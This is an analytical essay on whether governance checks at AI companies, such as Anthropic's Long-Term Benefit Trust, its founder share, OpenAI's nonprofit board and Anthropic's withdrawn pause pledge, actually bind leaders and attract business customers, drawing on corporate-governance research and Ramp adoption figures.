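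### Defences and founders' votes as companies age

A company's age seems to explain much of the disagreement. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) followed 2,283 companies that went public in the United States between 1997 and 2011. It compared how many of six common takeover defences each company had with the company's Tobin's q, which is roughly its market value divided by the value of its assets.

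At the IPO, each additional takeover defence was associated with a Tobin's q 0.283 higher and an estimated $23.0 million in extra company value. Among companies at least ten years past their IPO, each additional defence was associated with a q 0.173 lower, and the estimated loss in value at ten years was $41.5 million. The relationship turned negative about four or five years after the IPO.

The reversal also appeared among the 544 companies that lasted at least ten years. Among them, takeover defences were associated with higher company values at the IPO, had no measurable association with value at four years, and were associated with lower values at ten. Differences in which companies survived are therefore unlikely to fully explain the reversal, even though other firms had acquired nearly half of the sample by 2014 and about a quarter had left the stock exchange for other reasons.

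One proposed explanation is that the benefits of takeover defences shrink while the defences stay in place. Young companies often depend on a few customers and partners, and their managers usually own much of the stock, so they bear much of the cost of their own mistakes. Both conditions weaken as companies age, yet 93.3 percent of the companies never removed a defence after the IPO. Those that did had a smaller decline. The figures for the IPO itself are the least reliable, because companies choose their defences at that point with their prospects in mind.

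These results are weaker evidence than they may appear that checks on founders benefit a company. A takeover defence protects managers from shareholders, so it prevents a new owner from breaking the managers' promises but doesn't stop the managers from breaking them. A founder with most of the votes gives customers stronger protection of the same kind, since nobody can buy control of the company unless the founder agrees to sell. Johnson and colleagues use the value of having a founder as chief executive as one sign that a company benefits from commitments to its partners. Anthropic's trust could reassure customers in a similar way if it stopped new investors from changing the company's direction. The studies suggest that some customers value stability, but they don't show whether independent trustees or an entrenched founder provides it better.

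They also leave out the companies most like SpaceX and Meta, because the sample excludes any company with two classes of shares. Studies of dual-class companies, which have supervoting shares, fill part of this gap and find a similar life cycle. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at the IPO, but the premium disappeared within a decade. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found that dual-class companies also became less productive and less innovative with age, relative to single-class ones.

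In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose extra votes expire after a set period with those whose extra votes last indefinitely. Soon after the IPO, investors valued the two groups about equally. Seven or more years later, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a substantial discount to the others. Founders who agree to an expiry date may differ from those who refuse, so the expiry date may not have caused the discount. Even so, the comparison is more relevant to AI companies than most of this literature, because both groups began under founder control and only one had accepted a limit on it.

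These studies support letting founders control young companies but limiting that control as the companies age. Meta went public in 2012 and Google in 2004, so both are well past the age at which the average premium disappears. SpaceX and Anthropic are new to the stock market. If they follow the average pattern, their investors may accept the founders' power now and later regret that it has no end date.

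### Directors and foundations that can overrule managers

Studies of independent directors test more directly whether overseeing managers improves a company's performance. The best known is Bhagat and Black's *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), which covered more than 900 large American companies. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the share of directors who were independent minus the share who worked for the company. They then tested whether independence was correlated with several measures of long-term performance, including Tobin's q, return on assets and share returns.

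Studies of other industries did not find that independent boards gave companies a competitive advantage. In one study of large American companies, those with low profits tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that doing so helped. This is evidence against a simple rule that more independence brings more profit. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a board veto, because most of the boards already had a majority of independent directors, so the study mainly compared fairly independent boards with very independent ones. It also could not show how often directors had refused a chief executive anything.

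In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Nguyen and Nielsen studied how share prices changed when independent directors died suddenly, an event outside the companies' control. Prices fell by about 0.85 percent on average, so investors apparently valued these directors. Part of the fall may reflect the loss of a particular person's skills or the difficulty of finding a replacement.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied American reforms of the early 2000s that forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. Frontier AI companies are hard for outsiders to learn about because much of the important information is technical, confidential and only months old. This evidence suggests that their independent directors would need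 expert staff or unusually good access to information to do much good.

*Independent Boards and Innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) examined how the same reforms affected corporate research. Companies whose boards became independent obtained more patents, but mostly in technologies they already knew. This is roughly what we would expect if the handicap claim were true. Outside directors may get more work out of a research department while making it less willing to try something unfamiliar. However, patents are a poor measure of progress in AI because companies keep many of their methods secret.

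A board's effect may also depend on its other powers. A study by Brickley, Coles and Terry, reviewed by Karpoff and Wittry, found that poison pills raised share prices at companies with independent boards. Investors may have trusted these directors to use the pill for shareholders' benefit. If so, protection from takeovers and oversight of managers can work together, and Anthropic's early design aimed for roughly this combination.

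Foundation ownership is closer still to the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These foundations have no owners and follow charters that their founders wrote. Those that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg each hold roughly three quarters of the votes with less than a third of the capital, so outside investors supply most of the money but cannot take control.

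Standard theory predicts that foundation-owned companies should do badly, because nobody in charge stands to get rich if they succeed. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than comparable firms. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies also had better reputations and kept their employees for longer.

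These findings fit the claim of a competitive advantage better than the research on boards does. A company that is not for sale and has no family waiting for dividends can make long-term promises to its staff and customers. But foundation-owned companies are an unusual group. Their founders had usually built a successful business before giving it away, so the companies' better reputations could also reflect age and past success. Danish law and tax rules have also shaped the results.

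Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's management, for example when different people sat on the two boards. This is probably because managers who make up the foundation's board have little reason to question their own decisions. This concern applies to OpenAI to the extent that the same people serve on the foundation's board and the company's.

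Novo Nordisk is a recent example of a foundation using its votes. In October 2025, after the company lost ground in the weight-loss drug market, its chair and six other independent directors said they would leave following a dispute with the foundation over how far and how fast to change the board. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair. The foundation wanted faster change than the independent directors did, whereas the usual fear is that outside owners slow a company down. The appointment also reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable.

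### Investors in public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation might have trouble raising money if investors expected its directors to sacrifice profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examined nearly 300 such companies that had raised venture capital and found that ordinary profit-seeking funds were willing to invest in them. The amounts were typically smaller than in other venture deals, and the companies were at an earlier stage.

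Younger companies raise less money whatever their legal form, so the smaller amounts do not show that investors penalised this form. The fact that funds invested also does not show that they paid full price. Measuring a discount would require comparing companies that differ only in legal form, and founders who choose this form probably differ in other ways too. The sample also leaves out companies that tried to raise money and failed.

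In 2021 the software company Veeva became the first listed American company to convert to a public benefit corporation, with nearly all the votes cast by its shareholders in favour. Its customers are drug makers that rely on its systems for years at a time, so it had an obvious reason to want to look dependable. The vote shows that shareholders of a profitable company did not see the form as a serious threat. Directors of a public benefit corporation answer only to shareholders, so the result is unsurprising, and the form probably gives customers little extra protection.

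### How far the results apply to AI companies

There are too few frontier AI companies to study with these methods. Johnson and colleagues averaged over thousands of companies, so one successful product or one bad chief executive hardly affected their results. Among five or six companies, a single successful model can change the ranking. An average effect of a few percent on company value would also be too small to detect given how much AI companies differ in growth. Even if every result above were correct, the results would provide little evidence about whether Anthropic or SpaceX in particular gains from its arrangements.

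Johnson and colleagues found the same reversal in the benefits of defences when they measured maturity by sales growth instead of years. On that measure, a company whose sales are still multiplying counts as young whatever its age, and it would keep the benefit until its growth slowed. The benefits may therefore not fade sooner at AI companies, even though these companies change as much in two years as most do in ten.

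It is less certain that AI customers resemble the customers in the bonding studies, who had tied their own products to one supplier. The benefit in those studies was greatest where switching was hardest. Some AI customers also depend on one company this way, such as a cloud provider that builds data centres around one developer's needs. But a business that only sends text to a model over the internet can often switch to another with modest effort, so it has less reason to care who will control its supplier in five years, and therefore to pay for a commitment.

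AI companies also need far more outside money than the typical foundation-owned company. Danish foundations can be patient partly because their companies finance much of their growth from profits and borrow little. An AI developer that must raise tens of billions of dollars every year or two has to satisfy investors each time, and they can ask it to weaken its governance checks as a condition of investing, a pressure that Carlsberg's foundation seldom faces.

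The largest difference is that nearly all of the studies measure benefits to the company, its shareholders or its business partners. If a board stopped a company from releasing a dangerous product, this would appear in the data as lower sales, unless the product would have harmed the company itself. Independent directors could therefore prevent a good deal of harm to outsiders even though the studies find that they do not raise profits. Likewise, a finding that some check raises a company's value would not show that it makes anyone outside the company safer.

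## Whether the checks bind, and whether outsiders can tell

A check on an AI company's leaders has commercial value only if it can stop them and customers can see this. Anthropic is the best test of both conditions because it had to disclose in its prospectus who elects whom.

### Seven seats at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders can fill all three of those seats when they agree, because their Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic says the trust elects a majority of the board, which is true only if the seventh seat counts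 as the trust's.

Suppose the trustees wanted the board to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other founders wanted to keep him. Dismissing him would take four of the seven votes. The trustees could put three willing people on the board, but they could not replace an unwilling seventh director unless the committee agreed. The founders are also limited, because the committee can refuse the trust's candidate but cannot nominate its own.

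The table shows how two kinds of vote would go if a simple majority decided and the other six directors voted as the people who elected them wished.

| Seventh director | Dismissing a chief executive whom the founders support | Approving a deal that the founders want and the trustees oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trustees | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 4 |
| Sides with the founders | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
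| Seat is empty | Fails, 3 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 |

While the seat is empty, the trust's three directors can block anything that needs the board's approval, but they cannot remove the CEO or stop a decision that management makes without asking the board. So the trust is better placed to block a merger than to change how Anthropic trains and tests its models from week to week.

Real directors would be less predictable than this, because they use their own judgement once elected and the trustees' only remedy is to replace them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine directors' or managers' everyday decisions, and that in a dispute it "may not be able to remove a majority".

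Anthropic emphasises the financial disinterest of the trustees who choose its directors. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, but the directors, who vote on the board's decisions, can. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of additional stock at the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Money in such a fund goes to charity, so Hastings would not personally profit from the fund's shares.

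The trust was also slow to get its board majority. In 2024 Time reported that the trust elected one of five directors and would gain the right to elect a second that July and a third that November, because Anthropic had already passed the required fundraising milestones. But Anthropic did not announce a trust-appointed majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the record on a forum, answered "Kinda" to whether the trust really elected a majority.

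For about 17 months, the trust had fewer directors than its terms apparently allowed. The stronger checks of Anthropic's early years were therefore weaker in practice than on paper during a period when the company won many of its customers.

### How the founders got their share

Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, without the founder share that a later amendment added. In August, The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power* cited a report in The Information that the company was preparing the change to shield its leaders from outside shareholders. The change would give them extra votes for the first time. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that by 24 September Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the plan, which resembled the founders' arrangement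 at the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October.

The Legal 500 pointed out that issuing the share just before the offering would qualify Anthropic for Nasdaq's exemptions from the first day of trading. It contrasted Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose founders tried to add similar control seven years after going public and ended up in court.

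Four of the seven founders can usually direct the whole 50.1 percent, although some decisions need a larger majority among them (Libnanews, *Anthropic*). Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through ordinary shares. If all seven vote those shares with the 50.1 percent, they cast about 61 percent of the vote, but the rules for the Class F share leave them free to vote their own shares as they like.

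Anthropic defended the change by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. This is a standard argument for founder control, though Anthropic is the main example of checked governance. The argument has some force because, without the founder share, investors would choose three of the seven directors, and after the listing those investors could include people who bought in to push for faster releases. The founder share protects Anthropic's promises from new owners, much as takeover defences do, but it does not protect anyone from the founders.

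Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. This seems right. The 50.1 percent does little to reduce the trust's power directly, since it applies to seats the trust never filled. The founders' influence over the seventh seat matters more, because it can turn the trust's majority into a minority. Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, was more critical of the founders' votes, saying that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

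The most worrying fact for the claim that such checks bind is how quickly this one changed. In under five months, with a listing approaching, Anthropic replaced a draft in which the trust was the only special source of control with one that gave the founders more votes than everyone else combined. A customer who had relied on the June arrangement would have had no say in the change.

### Who can overrule the trust

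When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped draft the arrangement called this a failsafe, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages required. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not assess the failsafe without them. If Amazon and Google held enough shares, they might reach the threshold with little help. Even if the two companies never used this power, the trustees might avoid anything that would provoke them to use it.

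Several readers thought "powerless" went too far. One argued that the word would be accurate only if investors could easily stop the trust, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5 percent. He compared the trust to an American president, who has considerable power even though Congress can override a veto. The 2024 version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave the trust some further protection by requiring at least 75 percent of the board to approve changes to the trust's position, so two of five directors could block a change. However, the trust also operated under a separate agreement that remained private.

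Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the terms secret because they were strong. Investors who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive might have been unhappy to learn that Anthropic's trustees had real power. This is speculation, but it raises a problem for the claim that such checks give a company a competitive advantage. A company may have good reason to hide a working check from some people, such as investors, which makes it hard to show the check to anyone else.

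Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, regard the shareholders' override as the best part of the design. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their paper on what they call mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Fried expects guardians who can lose their posts to back off when investors strongly object, so they can push a company in some direction but not very far.

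Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that the brand would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold pension holdings in Unilever, and the company's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though the dispute probably did not cause the whole drop. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

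The directors imposed large costs on the owner, who then found a way around them. Fried and Reiter concluded that guardians whom nobody can remove are dangerous to investors and to their own cause. They count only three companies that have ever had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. That count leaves out the Danish foundations, which have controlled large companies with much less trouble, possibly because they own substantial stakes and bear some of the cost of their decisions.

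Fried's argument is more reassuring for investors than for customers. If trustees give way when investors object strongly enough, the check will be weakest when the most money is at stake, which is the situation that worries customers who fear Anthropic will break a promise for profit.

The power to override the trust now seems to lie partly inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which is supposed to check the founders. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and let them vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

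It is hard to predict how staff would vote. Some Anthropic employees have called for slower training of new models, so they might side with the trustees against the founders. But many employees own stock and would lose a lot of money if a decision sharply reduced its value.

The founders' control can end, though not on a fixed date. If fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust keeps its power to appoint directors if its own share still exists. KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust may therefore become much stronger one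 day, but that matters little to a business signing a two-year contract.

### OpenAI's board uses its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. Their reasons reportedly included concerns about safety. Anthropic's trustees have never had to take such a step. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. Altman had helped design this structure, which was meant to protect the development of powerful AI from commercial pressure.

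Investors had no legal power to overrule OpenAI's directors, though Microsoft, the largest investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for Altman's return. The staff had more leverage. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them held valuable equity that the crisis had put at risk. Because the employees had somewhere to go, the directors had to take seriously the possibility that holding firm would leave the company with almost no staff.

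Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and OpenAI began recruiting directors with more conventional business experience.

Businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models could not know whether the people who maintained those models would still work at OpenAI the following week. Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology presented the crisis as an opportunity for Anthropic, although Anthropic had to reassure its own clients and investors that the same thing could not happen to it.

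A spokesperson said accurately that the trust could not remove the chief executive, but did not mention that the trust was due to gain the right to elect most of the board, and that a board can dismiss a chief executive. NDTV Profit also noted in 2026 that the trust's influence works through the directors it elects.

Dario Amodei told Time that the crisis had made him feel that Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made a similar event much harder. This defence is reasonable if the danger is a small board acting suddenly. It is less convincing as a reason for customers to trust the check, since Amodei is praising the structure for making a dismissal unlikely.

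Customers mostly want a supplier they depend on to stay the same. A board that can refuse to loosen the company's privacy rules helps with that. A board that can dismiss the chief executive without warning, as OpenAI's clients saw its board do, may itself cause disruption. But the two powers are hard to separate, because the directors' main remedy against a chief executive who ignores their refusal is to replace him. If everybody knows they would never do that, they have little authority to refuse anything.

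Participants in the discussion of Anthropic's trust disagreed about whether OpenAI's board was bound to fail. One pointed out that prediction markets had often given Altman less than a 50 percent chance of a quick return, and thought the dismissal could have lasted if the facts had been slightly different. Another replied that the odds showed only how little traders knew. If Microsoft's position and the staff's alternatives were stronger than outsiders realised, the board might have failed under almost any circumstances. The market odds cannot settle this, but they suggest that outsiders could not tell how strong the check was even while the directors were using it.

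Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. In his account, Altman stayed, the directors most concerned with safety left, and several researchers who shared their concerns followed. Two senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later founded their own companies, and Gioino noted that they gave neither one a guardian structure. This is only suggestive, since new companies have other reasons to keep governance simple. Toner and McCauley themselves later wrote in The Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of enormous profits, and called on governments to play an active role.

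OpenAI kept a form of nonprofit control through its 2025 restructuring, and a safety committee of its foundation can veto decisions on safety and security. Fried said Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly every foundation director also sits on it. Directors who serve on both boards would have to overrule decisions they had helped make. Fried doubts they will do anything drastic soon, and he worries more about their successors.

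### The pledge to pause

A company can also bind itself by publishing a rule. Anthropic did this in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy divided models into safety levels and set the safeguards required at each. Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that a longtime critic of the company recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

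Anthropic removed the pledge in the policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

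The case for the revision is that a pause by one company may accomplish very little. If a rival is only weeks behind, it can release an equally dangerous model while the careful company waits and loses money and influence it could have used to improve matters. Even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want more checks, accept much of this. Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will not slow down alone and wants any agreement on the pace of development to cover the whole industry.

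But Anthropic could have reasoned this way in 2023, when it made the pledge. A promise to pause constrains a company mainly when rivals are close, because that is when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic exempted itself in that situation and kept the promise for cases where pausing would set it back least. The exemption also leaves room for judgement, since companies can easily disagree about what counts as a significant lead.

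The old policy may still have affected Anthropic's behaviour before 2026, since employees who believed it bound them may have tested models more carefully or prepared safeguards earlier. But the pledge failed as a credible commitment, because Anthropic could withdraw it and did so when competition made it hard to keep. The revision is weaker evidence about the trust, whose appointees did not become a majority of the board until about two months later.

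Anybody could read the policy and notice when its wording changed, which was its one advantage over the trust, but it turned out to be easy to drop. The trust is harder to abolish. For most of its existence, though, outsiders could not read the rules that determined how strong it was, so customers choosing between suppliers had to guess.

### What outsiders can see

The Anthropic prospectus has made it easier for outsiders to assess the company's checks, at least if they have time and legal training, but probably not many people use it. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing. He told the New York Times that few of their questions concerned governance, which he regarded as one of the company's crucial assets. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a technology investor, thought the layers of control could make it hard for investors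 to understand who governs the company. Purchasing managers are unlikely to study the structure if professionals with billions of dollars to invest find it obscure or unimportant.

Independent experts have not agreed either. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors can remove the guardians if they go too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticises the trust for the same feature, since it could make the trustees subordinate to investors. An outsider's rating of a company's oversight therefore depends heavily on whom the rater wants it to protect. Douglas Chia, who advises companies on governance at Rutgers Law School, said he could not really compare Anthropic's structure to anything else. Davis's group said it would "wait and see".

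Past decisions would be better evidence than these opinions. There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust removing a director, or of its board refusing something that management wanted. Anthropic's restraint, including its limited release of Mythos Preview, appears to have come from its managers. Altman's dismissal is the clearest case of a board acting against the head of a leading AI company, and it was reversed after five days.

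The absence of known vetoes is hard to interpret. Trustees might never need to act because managers drop plans they expect the trust to oppose, which would mean the check is working well. They might also never act because they are passive or because the founders would win any dispute. Outsiders can't distinguish these situations until there is a serious conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Fried suggested that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but that is a long time for customers choosing a supplier now to wait.

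Outsiders also have little power to enforce these checks. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue the board for neglecting its public purpose. He said the company's legal form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". A customer can sue over a broken contract, but not over the trustees' failure to use their powers.

Gadinis expects the stock market listing to help, because a public company has to disclose more and has reasons to answer investors' questions. He thinks this pressure could matter as much as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. If the trust replaced a director, for example, investors would probably hear of it quickly and ask why. They would be less likely to hear that managers had quietly dropped a plan after a trustee objected, though working checks may operate this way more often.

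## Business customers

Anthropic suggested in its prospectus that its focus on safety may attract business customers. It also warned that a safety lapse could hurt it more than it would hurt other companies. Both statements concern reputation rather than the trust. The warning does point to a restraint, since a company with more to lose from a lapse has more reason to prevent one.

It is harder to find out whether the trust itself wins customers, because sales figures show what businesses bought but not why. They still allow a rough test. If businesses pay for governance, sales should change at least a little when a company's governance changes or the public learns more about it.

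### Which developers businesses pay

Ramp, which issues corporate cards and handles bills for American companies, publishes monthly figures on which AI developers its customers pay. Its index draws on more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), so a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions.

Ramp's customers are more likely than other businesses to be startups and technology companies, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia said that the figures may miss free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

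Ramp also has a possible conflict of interest. Several of its investors, including Coatue and Singapore's GIC, have also invested in Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). This doesn't seem to have made Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, kinder to Anthropic. On the day he reported that it had overtaken OpenAI, he also published a list of reasons to doubt its prospects, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

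The table shows Ramp's figures alongside the state of Anthropic's governance in the same months. The October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), the January figures from Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and the April figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The September figures come from SaaStr, and the October 2026 figures from Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

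| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's governance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | The trust elects fewer directors than its terms apparently allow; the pledge to pause is in force |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | No change |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Anthropic has dropped the pledge; the trust's appointees become a majority of the board |
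| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | The founders ask shareholders for 50.1% of general votes |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | The public prospectus describes the founder share |

The early and late rows are not strictly comparable because Ramp has revised its figures. Its year-earlier comparison now gives October 2025 figures of 16.6 percent for Anthropic and 40.6 percent for OpenAI, both higher than first published. Some of OpenAI's apparent recovery after April may come from this revision.

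Anthropic's rise is too large for the revision to explain, but the timing does not fit the idea that businesses chose it for its governance. Fewer than 1 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in mid-2023, the year it set up the trust, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. The share was about 4 percent in January 2025. It rose by almost 15 percentage points between January and April 2026, the same period in which Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training. The withdrawal may have put off some customers, but new ones far outnumbered them. The trust gained its board majority in April, too late to explain much of the rise.

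A nonprofit appointed OpenAI's board throughout the year to April 2026, but OpenAI's business adoption grew by only 0.3 percent in that time, while Anthropic's quadrupled. If both companies had a check, having one cannot explain why Anthropic's adoption grew faster. Customers might have preferred Anthropic's particular check, but they would have had to study both companies closely to form that preference.

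Most of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. In early 2026, 19.5 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic. Kharazian reported that 16 percent paid both developers, twice the share of a year earlier, which amounts to roughly four in five of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. Kharazian suggested that companies may use different models for different teams, or may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. Either way, a business that already pays two developers has some protection if one of them changes course, so it has less need of a board that promises stability.

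### Who supplies the revenue

Counting businesses also hides how few of them matter to revenue. SaaStr reported that 1 percent of the firms on Ramp account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 the median firm in that top group spent $9,568 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spent $15.70. Anthropic took 60.5 percent of token spending on Ramp in one week of October, a much larger lead than its share of businesses suggests. (A token is the small unit of text by which developers bill for use of their models.)

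The biggest spenders pay mostly for programming. In October, engineering made up 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose, according to Inc. Russia. Freedom Bunker wrote that two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue in 2025.

These customers resemble the manufacturers in the research on takeover defences, which had designed their products around one supplier's component. Companies whose products run on Claude are the buyers most likely to have a reason to read Anthropic's charter. But they can also measure precisely which model writes the best code, and they will lose users if they pick a worse one.

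The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, SpaceX is one of Anthropic's largest customers even though it is the company closest to pure founder control, which Anthropic is best known for limiting. SpaceX presumably has reasons other than Anthropic's governance for buying Claude.

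### Coding, clouds and word of mouth

Ramp attributes Anthropic's success to its products, not its governance. In Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*, Kharazian credited a model built for coding, followed by Claude Code and Cowork, which were easy to use and won over a wider public. Ramp's researchers attributed Google's weak position largely to models that lag in coding and in agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out over many steps on its own. This explanation has the advantage of covering several companies. A governance explanation would have to account for why Google, with a hired chief executive and an ordinary board, reached only 4.5 percent of businesses in January.

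Kharazian also named a cause closer to reputation. Anthropic became popular with the public as an opponent of the Trump administration after its dispute with the Pentagon, though he said it remained to be seen how much a developer's perceived politics matter. That popularity came from a decision by Anthropic's managers, which a founder who owned every share could also have made.

Apple is an older example. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recalled that the company refused to help American investigators unlock a murderer's phone. The refusal drew heavy criticism at first, but privacy later became part of Apple's brand. Apple earned that reputation without a trust or a special class of directors. Eadicicco and Goldman also suggested that the limits Anthropic used to build its brand might now hinder its success.

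Availability is another confounder. Businesses can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so many can buy it from a supplier they already have. This spares them a new contract and often a new security review. It also puts the cloud provider between the customer and Anthropic, and the customer may be relying mainly on the provider's promises.

Employees often bring Claude into a business before anyone in purchasing looks at it. Anthropic told investors that people who use it on their own "become advocates within their organizations", and that use then spreads to teams and whole companies. An employee who recommends a tool because it saved her time has not compared the vendors' boards of directors. The purchasing department might compare them later, but rejecting Claude at that point would mean taking away a tool that staff already like.

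### The slowdown of 2026

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing about 144 percent in the second quarter. Revenue increased by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from metered use. Customers who pay this way can cut their spending within days if they lose confidence, so sales are a more sensitive test of customer confidence than in an industry with long contracts.

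None of the three explanations that circulated involved the trust. Mowshowitz first blamed the models, saying that users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, impressed them. He also mentioned Anthropic's terms for storing customers' data and claims that business is slower in summer. Kharazian attributed the wider slowdown in AI spending mainly to falling prices. Inc. Russia cited analysts who saw weaker corporate demand and a price war with OpenAI.

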